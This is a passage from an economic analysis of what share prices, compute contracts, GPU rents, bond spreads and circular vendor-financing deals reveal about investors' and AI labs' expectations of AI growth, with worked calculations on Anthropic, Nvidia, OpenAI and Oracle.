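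Profits can also move between firms without any change in the total. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported on 4 December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below its target, as it fell behind Anthropic. If some of Anthropic's gains came at OpenAI's expense, Anthropic's rising share price partly reflects competition between the two firms rather than higher total profits. Observers can't subtract OpenAI's loss in value from Anthropic's gain, because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly.

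The money might also come from workers. If Anthropic's customers paid it $423 billion in 2031, recovered all of that by employing fewer people, and produced the same output as before, that revenue would justify Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation without any economic growth. Conversely, if competition between labs drove the price of AI down to its cost, living standards could rise sharply while the labs' shares did badly.

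### Why a share gives no date

The calculations for Anthropic all assumed that it would mature in 2031, but the share price doesn't imply a particular year. With the other assumptions unchanged, $83 a share is equally consistent with Anthropic maturing in 2029 with revenue of $337 billion, in 2036 with $745 billion, or in 2041 with $1.3 trillion. Revenue would have to grow 71% a year for three years in the first case and 22% a year for fifteen years in the last. A share price reflects the value of all future profits, so a small success soon can be worth the same as a large one later.

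*Dividend futures* would distinguish a boom expected in a particular year from a steady chance of one each year. Each contract pays an amount equal to the dividends that the firms in a share index distribute in one named year. Traders buy and sell them on the S&P 500 and on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large European firms, for years up to about a decade ahead. If the contracts for 2029, 2030 and 2031 each cost 3% more than the one before, and the contract for 2032 cost 20% more, investors would seem to expect something to happen in 2032. If they instead saw a 5% chance each year of a boom that doubled dividends, the price of each contract relative to the previous year's would be about 5% higher than it otherwise would be. Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen used dividend futures in this way in 2020 to estimate how the pandemic had changed investors' growth expectations over different horizons.

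Dividend futures have drawbacks as a guide to AI. They leave out buybacks, and they cover a broad index, where gains and losses from AI partly cancel. Dividends might fall at the start of a boom, since firms in Wachter and Wachter's model respond to a boom by investing heavily. The prices of these contracts also need the same adjustment for the worth of a dollar as the price of any other claim.

Options also have fixed dates. An option to buy a share at a set price is worth something at its expiry only if the share trades above that price. An observer can estimate the risk-adjusted probability that the share will end above a given level by comparing the prices of two options whose set prices are close to that level. Traders exchanged almost 500,000 option contracts on Anthropic by noon on 24 November, according to Inquisitr, and were split between betting on a further fall and on a rebound.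 But listed options on single firms rarely run beyond about three years. They also help date only movements in the share price, and Anthropic's first two weeks show that these can happen without any obvious news about AI.

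## What do compute contracts and data-centre debt reveal?

A compute contract specifies amounts and dates, while a share price reflects all of a firm's future profits at once. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, by 2045. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17.0 billion, and at that pace the promised payments equal about 13 years of revenue. They suggest that its managers expect enormous growth, but how strongly depends on what Anthropic would still owe if the growth didn't come.

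### Four kinds of promise

Either side can walk away from a *letter of intent* at almost no cost, but news reports often treat it as a deal. In July 2026 reporters put a financing plan between Nvidia and OpenAI at $600 billion. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee covering $105 billion of OpenAI's rent, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of AI deals.

A *cancellable lease* lets the customer stop paying after a notice period. Anthropic has two agreements to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity until 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. But either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Three months of payments come to about $9 billion, and PitchBook estimated that moving the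 work elsewhere quickly would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic roughly a tenth of the $120.5 billion.

A *firm purchase commitment* obliges the customer to buy a stated quantity of goods, such as chips. If demand is lower than expected, the customer still owns the chips and can sell them, probably at a loss.

A customer with a *take-or-pay contract* must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less, and it can't store the unused hours to sell later. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft work this way. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.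 It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it, though it can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

A small calculation shows how much confidence each promise requires. Suppose that computing capacity costs $1 and earns $2 if demand arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. In October Anthropic reported that it was earning more than $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Write p for the probability that demand arrives, and f for the part of the $1 that the customer loses if it doesn't. Signing pays off on average if

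p × 1 > (1 − p) × f, which means p > f / (1 + f)

| Promise | Part of the cost lost if demand fails | Lowest probability of demand that justifies signing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | None | Anything above 0% |
| Lease cancellable at short notice | 10% | 9% |
| Purchase of chips that resell for 40% of their price | 60% | 38% |
| Take-or-pay contract | 100% | 50% |

A manager who thought demand would probably fail could still reasonably sign the cancellable lease. The manager would need to think demand had about an even chance of holding up to justify a take-or-pay contract, or a better chance once staff and other costs come out of the $2.

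Even a take-or-pay contract is weaker evidence if the customer could go bankrupt. As Zinner points out, the contract gives the supplier a right to payment but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Anthropic has about $250 billion, including the money from its listing, and has promised to pay $900.9 billion. If AI demand collapsed, its shareholders would lose the $250 billion and its suppliers would bear the rest. On the table's assumptions, a customer that can lose only 28% of the cost can justify signing with just a 22% probability that the demand will materialise. Because the suppliers bear the remaining risk, they have to believe in the demand too.

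### What Anthropic has promised

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because the company left the overall figure blank in its October filing and gave several overlapping partial figures. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion in another on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on prices, delivery and other conditions.

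*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and its signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Its managers clearly became more confident, but they also had much more money to commit, and Anthropic had been turning away demand that it lacked the computing capacity to serve.

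| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The schedule gives dates, which a share price doesn't, but they are mostly the dates of construction projects and expiring leases. The payments shrink after 2030 because Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings and power early and choose the chips later, not because it expects AI to fade. Its equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data-centre agreements start with 20-year terms. Much of the money due after 2030 is therefore probably for buildings and electricity, and Anthropic would have to sign new contracts to fill those buildings with chips.

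Discounting also shrinks the total. Anthropic's cost of borrowing for chip rent is 9% a year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, with payments spread evenly within each period, $900.9 billion is worth about $550 billion today.

### What revenue would pay for it?

We can infer a revenue forecast from these contracts by estimating either how much revenue Anthropic needs to avoid running out of money or how much it needs for the contracts to be a good investment.

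Anthropic could just about pay for everything in its table of commitments, and so avoid bankruptcy, without growing at all. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion on computing and, leaving out a non-cash charge, about $5.7 billion on everything else. If its revenue stays at $68 billion a year and its other costs at $23 billion, it will have $45 billion a year left for computing, or $192 billion by the end of 2030. With the $250 billion it holds, that makes $442 billion, against $451.6 billion due by then. Its $14.8 billion of undrawn credit would cover the gap. After 2030 the $45 billion a year would exceed the average payment of $30 billion.

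This is a best case for a company with no growth. It leaves out the extra Google-designed chips and any payments to SpaceX beyond those in the total. It also assumes customers stay, although rivals would keep improving their models. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. If its revenue halved and its other costs didn't fall, the money would run out in about 2029.

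The result fits what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. If it still does so, its commitments reflect what its managers consider a bad outcome, and their central forecast must be much higher. Treating $900.9 billion as the managers' central forecast of demand would probably underestimate their optimism. But Anthropic made nearly all of its current commitments after Amodei spoke, and it may have become less cautious.

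Anthropic needs much more revenue for the contracts to be a good investment. Computing cost 48% of its revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. If that share averages 50%, the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 would require $903 billion of revenue over the same period.

| Yearly revenue growth | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue | Yearly revenue rate at the end of 2030 |
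|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $288 billion | 157% | $68 billion |
| 22% | $453 billion | 100% | $158 billion |
| 44% | $690 billion | 65% | $319 billion |
| 59% | $903 billion | 50% | $487 billion |

The 44% row shows the growth rate that justified the $83 share price in the reverse valuation above. At that rate Anthropic could easily pay its suppliers, but the payments would take about two-thirds of its revenue until 2030. The 59% row shows very fast growth over five years for a firm of this size, but the resulting revenue of $487 billion would be only about 1.5% of US GDP.

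The next year will show which row is closest. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects revenue for the four quarters from October 2026 at $81.7 billion if the recent slowdown continues and $193.6 billion if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace. The $70.7 billion due in that year would equal 87% of revenue in the first case and 37% in the second.

### How exit rights change the answer

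About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing came from agreements that a party could end or that would start only if a condition were met. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027, but Anthropic did not give dates for the rest. If all of it came due before the end of 2030, the firm commitments by then would be about $238 billion, and 25% yearly growth would be enough to keep spending on computing at half of revenue. If almost none of it did, the required growth would stay near 59%. That range is too wide for the contracts to be a good guide to the growth that Anthropic's managers expect.

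Many of these exits depend on the supplier. Lambda, a cloud company, must secure a lease on a building, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised only its best efforts to find financing. Anthropic can't use these conditions to leave whenever it likes, but they may reduce what it owes if demand for AI falls, because lenders would become reluctant to finance new data centres and some suppliers would fail to build them.

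SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, can also end their agreements on 90 days' notice. If a boom made computing much scarcer, SpaceX could keep the capacity or ask for a higher price. Anthropic's contracts therefore give it more protection against weak demand, and less computing in a boom, than the headline figure suggests.

Weaker suppliers may already be struggling to borrow. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to firms without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those firms for customers, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

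### The price of renting a GPU

The hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, is a more immediate signal than a 20-year contract. It rises when customers want more computing than data centres can supply. Because it covers a short period and involves no forecast of a firm's distant profits, it is one of the cleaner measures of current demand for AI.

Prices for the largest deals are rarely public, but we can estimate one. Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs, according to PitchBook. That is at most about $5,700 per GPU per month, or $7.80 an hour. This figure is rough because it covers several kinds of chip and includes the building, power and networking.

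The price difference between short and long contracts is more informative. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, half of its computing bill. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, as Rijo reported. Suppose that a GPU costs $4 an hour on a one-year contract and $3 an hour on a five-year contract. Ignoring interest, the five-year customer pays $15 for one hour in each year. The first hour is worth $4, so the other four must average $2.75. The two prices imply that rents will average almost a third less after the first year.

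That fall does not imply that demand for AI will weaken, because a GPU loses value as better chips appear, so its rent should fall even during a boom. Suppliers are also building quickly, and they give discounts for long contracts, which help them borrow. High short-term prices mean that computing is scarce now, but they are poor evidence about AI in 2035, since slow construction can cause a shortage as easily as strong demand can. For example, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents was arriving late, according to Sean.

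The price is also less of a market price than it looks. SpaceX earned $5,028 million from one unnamed customer in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic bought most of its short-term computing from a single seller, at a price that reflects one negotiation.

Futures on GPU rents would help because they would give a price for each future date, so observers would not have to compare contracts of different lengths. Like the juice futures in Roll's study, they would settle against a public price. But their prices would still reflect expected rents, which depend on chip supply as much as on what AI can do.

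### Lenders as a second opinion

While technology firms paid for data centres out of their own profits, their spending was evidence only of what their managers believed. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues predicted that firms would have to move from cash flow to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banks and bond markets). By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a later BIS bulletin, described a rising share of the spending as financed by long-term debt and by complex arrangements that keep obligations off firms' balance sheets. This borrowing is also evidence of what lenders believe, because each loan needs a lender who thinks the borrower will repay it.

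The Federal Reserve measured the growth of debt tied to advanced computing in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. Firms had issued more than $680 billion of it by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg. This debt made up about 31% of bonds issued this year by financially strong non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put the total outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion, which does not include all private loans.

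On top of this, seven large firms have the $3 trillion of leases, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees mentioned earlier. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called that figure a "potential maximum nominal value". The firms will probably have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year, so most of what they have promised does not appear as debt in their accounts.

The sum of these figures and Anthropic's commitments would be a poor measure of belief, because the same expectation about Anthropic's customers can appear in three sets of accounts. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon $110.0 billion, about 19% of the cloud revenue that Amazon's customers have contracted for. Amazon then signs leases with data-centre owners, who use the leases to borrow from banks and funds.

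The Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Loan prices are a better guide than the survey to how worried lenders are, because lenders lose money if they misprice a loan.

### From a spread to a chance of default

Suppose a lender charges a borrower s more per year than the government pays. Each year the borrower defaults with probability q, and the lender then recovers a fraction R of the money. The lender breaks even against government bonds if the extra interest covers the expected loss:

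s ≈ q × (1 − R), so q ≈ s / (1 − R)

The same rule works for a *credit default swap*, an insurance contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, with the yearly premium in place of s.

Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion, according to Francis. Assuming government bonds of the same maturity yield 4.65%, the spread is 4 percentage points. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the implied probability of default is 4 / 0.6, or 6.7% a year. Over ten years, the implied probability is about 50%.

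| Recovery after default | Yearly default probability if the whole spread covers losses | If half of the spread is risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Lenders probably don't think Oracle has an even chance of defaulting within ten years. Part of the spread must be a premium for bearing risk. The 8.65% rate was the highest in the deal, so it probably applied to the longest bonds or to those that Oracle would repay last in a bankruptcy. Lenders recover little on bonds repaid last, which would put the estimate nearer the top row of the table. At a default rate of 2.2% a year, the chance of default over ten years is 20%, which is still high for a large, established company. Wachter and Wachter also calculate that, of the five firms, Oracle needed the largest AI boom to justify its spending.

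The recovery rate is especially uncertain for data centres. If an airline defaults, its lender can sell the planes to another airline. If AI demand collapsed, many lenders would be trying to sell used GPUs at the same time, and the price would be very low. A lower recovery rate means that a given spread implies a lower chance of default, so an observer who assumes the usual 40% recovery will probably overstate lenders' estimate of that chance.

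Anthropic's notes to Broadcom carry 9% interest, which implies a default probability of 7.3% a year, assuming the same government yield and a 40% recovery. The interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash, which justifies a higher rate. But Broadcom also supplies the equipment that the notes pay for, so it may have accepted a lower rate than an independent lender would. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt owed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so that company's lenders are mostly judging Broadcom's credit.

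Unlike share prices, bond spreads can be tied to particular years, because bonds of different lengths cover different periods. If a firm's three-year bonds have a spread of 1 point and its five-year bonds a spread of 2 points, lenders must be charging about 3.5 points a year for years four and five. If lenders recover 40% in a default, the implied yearly chance of default rises from 1.7% to 5.8% after the third year. A researcher could use this to estimate when lenders expect AI spending to disappoint, but not when they expect it to succeed.

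### Why lenders barely notice a boom

Suppose a firm owes $10 billion in five years and has no other debt. By then it might have failed and be worth $4 billion, have done ordinarily well and be worth $50 billion, or be worth $1 trillion because AI has transformed the economy. Lenders get the first $10 billion of whatever the firm is worth, and shareholders get the rest.

| Chance of failure | Chance of ordinary success | Chance of transformation | Expected payment to lenders | Expected value for shareholders |
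|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 5% | $9.4 billion | $83.5 billion |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | $9.4 billion | $131 billion |
| 15% | 80% | 5% | $9.1 billion | $81.5 billion |

When the chance of transformation doubles, the shares gain 57% and the debt gains nothing, because lenders receive the same $10 billion whether the firm is worth $50 billion or $1 trillion. When the chance of failure rises by 5 percentage points, the debt loses 3%, the shares lose 2%, and lenders would want a yearly spread of 1.9 points instead of 1.2. Lenders to AI firms therefore have good reason to study how those firms could fail, but almost no reason to form a view on whether AI will transform the economy.

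Transformative AI could ruin firms whose work it replaces, such as call-centre operators, and their lenders would then lose money. If spreads on these firms' debt rose while spreads on AI firms' debt fell, that would be better evidence that lenders expect a transformation than Oracle's borrowing costs are. It would not be decisive, since ordinary AI could also put a call-centre operator out of business.

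### Do shares and debt contradict each other?

Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, but warned that the boom depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. They saw the gap between share prices and debt pricing as a sign of that tension. One could argue further that, because both markets are valuing the same firms, one of them must be wrong.

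The example above shows why that doesn't follow. The first two rows have the same debt price but very different share prices, even though investors in both markets could agree on every probability. A wider range of possible outcomes can raise both share prices and spreads, because shareholders gain from the best outcomes and can lose no more than they paid, while lenders bear much of the loss in the worst ones. Anthropic can be worth $1.5 trillion and still have to pay 9% to borrow if investors think it could either become one of the world's largest firms or fail under its commitments.

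The gap is evidence against the belief that AI profits are nearly certain. If investors were sure that AI firms would earn what their share prices require, lending to those firms would be almost riskless, and they would borrow at close to the government's rate. Oracle and Anthropic borrow at higher rates, so their share prices must reflect the possibility of profits much higher than investors expect on average, as well as much lower.

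Spreads have also moved for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2026 the Fed reported that corporate bond spreads were low by historical standards while share valuations were high, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). Investors were accepting little extra return for risk in both markets, which makes it harder to read low spreads as confidence in AI firms.

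A better test would compare two prices that depend on the same outcome. A *put option* lets its owner sell a share at a set price. If that price is very low, the put pays out only if the share collapses, which is roughly when a credit default swap on the same firm would also pay out. Suppose that, after adjusting for risk, two-year puts on Oracle implied a 2% chance of collapse and two-year swaps implied 10%. Investors in the two markets would then disagree about the same event, and a trader could profit from the difference by buying the puts and selling insurance through the swaps. A trader could not do the same with a gap between Oracle's share price and its bond spread, because the share price also includes the chance of a boom, which the bond leaves out.

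## How does circular financing work, and how much of it is there?

Broadcom supplies Anthropic and also guarantees most of the debt behind the Google chips that Anthropic rents. Many other AI suppliers now support their customers in similar ways. Economists call it *vendor financing* when a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer, and the practice is far older than AI. *Compute-for-equity deals*, in which shares and computing capacity change hands together, are the newer form.

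### How suppliers fund their customers

The simplest method is for a supplier to buy shares in its customer. In July 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab run by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia expects the deal to let the lab increase its computing capacity about tenfold, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The firms published few terms, but an invented example shows how the money moves.

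Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. Its gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost it about $2.5 billion to supply. In effect, it has swapped those chips for shares priced at $10 billion. If the lab later fails, Nvidia writes off the $10 billion of shares, but it has lost only about $2.5 billion over the whole deal. If another buyer would have paid full price for the chips, Nvidia has also missed out on about $7.5 billion of profit.

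Real labs also pay salaries and electricity bills, so less of the money returns. It may also return through a third firm. According to *The AI Story Isn't Going in Circles*, a defence of such deals by the asset manager Neuberger Berman, Oracle announced a five-year, $300 billion contract in September 2025 to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, and agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced its plan to invest in OpenAI the same month. Any money it invested could therefore go to Oracle as payment for computing and return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

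In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with chips that will draw six gigawatts of power, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. According to AMD's filing, it also gave OpenAI *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips, and only if AMD's share price reaches rising targets, the last of which is $600. The price was about $165 just before the announcement.

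If OpenAI earned every warrant and AMD traded at $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt of chips. The shares act as a discount on the chips, paid for by AMD's other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the firm. Under US accounting rules, a firm that gives shares to a customer generally has to subtract their value from the revenue it reports. A supplier that buys its customer's shares at a fair price doesn't have to subtract anything, although both deals help the customer pay.

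Warrants can go to the supplier too. Between April and July 2026, Nvidia received warrants to buy up to $4.8 billion of shares in public companies that it did not name in its quarterly filing. It valued the warrants at $824 million.

**Guarantees of a customer's lease.** A young AI company needs a building and power before it can use any chips, but landlords and their lenders worry that it will fail before the lease ends. So Nvidia has promised to pay the rent of some AI cloud companies if they default. In July these guarantees covered at most $3.5 billion, over terms of five to seven years, and the cloud companies had set aside $712 million with a third party to cover part of the risk.

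A guarantee costs nothing on the day of signing, but it can save the customer a lot of interest. Nvidia's 20-year bonds, issued in June, pay 5.55%, while Anthropic's chip notes pay 9%. Borrowing at Nvidia's rate would save $345 million a year on each $10 billion of debt. The actual saving is probably smaller, because lenders won't treat a limited guarantee as equal to an Nvidia bond.

A chipmaker can make its chips cheaper to rent by guaranteeing their resale value. Suppose a leasing company buys chips for $100, rents them out for four years and then sells them. If it counts on getting only $10 for the used chips, it needs $22.50 a year in rent to recover its money, ignoring interest. If the chipmaker guarantees a resale price of $30, the leasing company needs only $17.50 a year. The customer pays 22% less, and the chipmaker still reports a sale at $100. But the chipmaker would lose $30 on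 each sale if used chips became worthless, which is most likely if demand for AI collapses. Broadcom's guarantee of the debt on Anthropic's Google chips protects lenders against much the same loss.

CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, and Nvidia owns shares in it. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others until April 2032. CoreWeave can therefore order more chips than it has customers for, and show its lenders that Nvidia must buy the unsold capacity.

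Nvidia has since signed many more agreements of this kind, which it valued at $36 billion in its filing for the quarter to late July 2026. The cloud companies buy Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting computing from them. The cloud companies can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell to a customer who pays more, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In some cases Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue from those customers. Nvidia may therefore pay nothing if demand is strong, but if demand is weak it rents back chips it has already sold.

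Nvidia also gives customers ordinary trade credit. They usually pay shortly after delivery, but some financially strong customers with large data-centre projects get between 90 days and a year to pay.

### Nvidia and OpenAI, from letter to contract

The best-documented circular deal changed size and form several times in eleven months. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in steps, as each gigawatt came into use.

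Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed in early December that Nvidia and OpenAI still had not signed a final agreement (Fortune, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal*, 2025). Nvidia also warned that the partnership might never result in one (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Says There’s No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed*). Many people took the plan for a finished deal, including Neuberger Berman, which wrote that Nvidia had "signed an agreement to invest up to $100 billion".

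In February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's accounts show net additions of $17.9 billion to all its holdings in private companies between late January and late April, so it probably had not paid the full $30 billion by then. Net additions were another $13.1 billion by late July. The notes on these investments give no figure for OpenAI alone, and Nvidia still owed $25 billion on investments promised to various firms.

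In July reporters learned that Nvidia was considering much larger deals: a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio and, separately, a plan to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, Axios reported. With Nvidia valued at about $5 trillion, that is a loss of roughly $225 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee. The price of insurance against an Nvidia default also had its largest intraday rise since active trading in it began the previous November.

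By 14 August the guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion. The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* that Nvidia reduced it because investors were worried about Nvidia's own exposure. Three days later Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion, which was $145 billion less than reported in July (Hong 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

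Most of that gap arises because the guarantee covers only part of the site. OpenAI is to be the customer for eight gigawatts, according to Nvidia (2026), but the guarantee covers only the first 4.25, or 53%. If the $250 billion was for the whole site, 53% of it would be $133 billion. The partial coverage would then explain about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction, and less generous cover for each gigawatt would explain the other $28 billion. Nvidia alone has the option to support the rest of the site later, so the headline figure could grow again without any change in the terms.

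| Date | Headline | What Nvidia had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion of OpenAI shares | Nothing binding |
| February 2026 | $30 billion of OpenAI shares | A share purchase, probably paid in instalments |
| July 2026 | $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of chip financing | Nothing binding |
| August 2026 | $105 billion guarantee | Rent and power payments up to that cap, if OpenAI defaults |

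Even $105 billion is an upper limit, and the sum guaranteed at any one time may never reach it. The developer, SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, will build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease on that phase begins, and the amount then falls over the 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its 2029 financial year, which starts at the end of January 2028. The guarantee covers only defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power bills at the site, and it ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

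In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. If the $350 billion of chips in the July reports was meant to fill all eight gigawatts, the first 4.25 gigawatts would hold about $186 billion of them. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would make about $139 billion in gross profit on those chips, more than the guarantee could cost it. This assumes that OpenAI pays for the chips before it defaults on the rent, and that Nvidia could not have sold them to anyone else.

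Shareholdings connect the same firms. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, months after OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in it. OpenAI will therefore be a tenant of SB Energy and an investor in it, alongside its chip supplier, Nvidia, and SB Energy's parent, SoftBank.

### Counting it

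BIS Bulletin 137 estimates that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. By value, 46.4% of these AI-to-AI deals also involved a supply relationship, meaning that the investor was a supplier or customer of the firm it invested in. Such deals match the definition of circular financing used here. If the two percentages can be multiplied, about a quarter of the money invested in AI firms over those five years was circular.

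A quarter is a lot for any industry, but most of the money still came from investors with no supply relationship to the firm they funded. The figure could overstate circular financing, because a deal counts in full even if the customer spends only a tenth of the money with its investor. It could also understate it. A count of pairs of firms would miss a loop such as the one through Oracle, and a measure of investment would miss a lease guarantee, because no money moves when the supplier signs it.

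The data also end before the largest deals. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI, the Ohio guarantee and the $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares that chip and cloud companies bought at its listing all came in 2026.

Nvidia's accounts show that its part in circular financing has grown quickly. In the six months to late July 2026, its net additions to private shareholdings were $31.0 billion, equal to 17% of its $177.8 billion of revenue. In the same period a year earlier, they were $0.9 billion, or 1% of revenue. Some of the newer money went to firms that buy little or nothing from Nvidia, so the 17% does not mean that Nvidia paid for 17% of its own sales. But a dollar invested in a customer can support more than a dollar of orders, because the added capital also lets the customer borrow more.

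Nvidia has promised more than it has recently invested. The table adds up what it had committed to in July and the Ohio guarantee it signed in August.

| Promise | Most that Nvidia could pay |
|---|---|
| Share purchases not yet paid for, in AI labs and other private firms | $25 billion |
| Computing capacity that AI clouds may not sell to others | $36 billion |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to hand over to other firms | $20 billion |
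| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site | $105 billion |
| Total | $189.5 billion |

The total is a little more than Nvidia's revenue for the previous six months. It combines payments that Nvidia will probably make, such as the share purchases, with payments it will make only if a customer defaults, and some of these payments extend into the 2040s. The total is a maximum, like the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion count of leases, contracts and guarantees at seven large technology firms. By late October, the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantees alone had risen to $118 billion, from $108.5 billion in August, but it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

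Nvidia could absorb these sums at its current rate of profit. It reported earning $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter to late October, so the full Ohio guarantee equals less than five months' profit. Such promises would be much riskier for a smaller supplier, and Nvidia's own profits would probably be much lower in any year when it had to pay.

The share of Nvidia's revenue that depends on this support is harder to estimate. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft account for 55% of its data-centre sales, and they don't need Nvidia's help to pay. But some of the chips they buy serve AI labs they have invested in, so their orders can be part of a different financing circle.

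### Why suppliers and customers make these deals

When Nvidia reported its results in August, Kress acknowledged that some people would call the deals circular financing, but said that the labs' growth is "limited by compute" rather than by technology or customer demand (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in this view, but Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity supports part of it. A lab that is short of capacity has good reason to trade some of its shares for early access to chips.

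Chip suppliers also need assured demand. In one quarter, Nvidia more than doubled its commitments to its own suppliers, from $119 billion to $279 billion. At a 75% gross margin, $279 billion of components and manufacturing would go into products worth about $1.1 trillion. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but it still has to find customers with enough land, power and credit to install a vast number of chips. Guaranteeing customers' leases directly eases that bottleneck.

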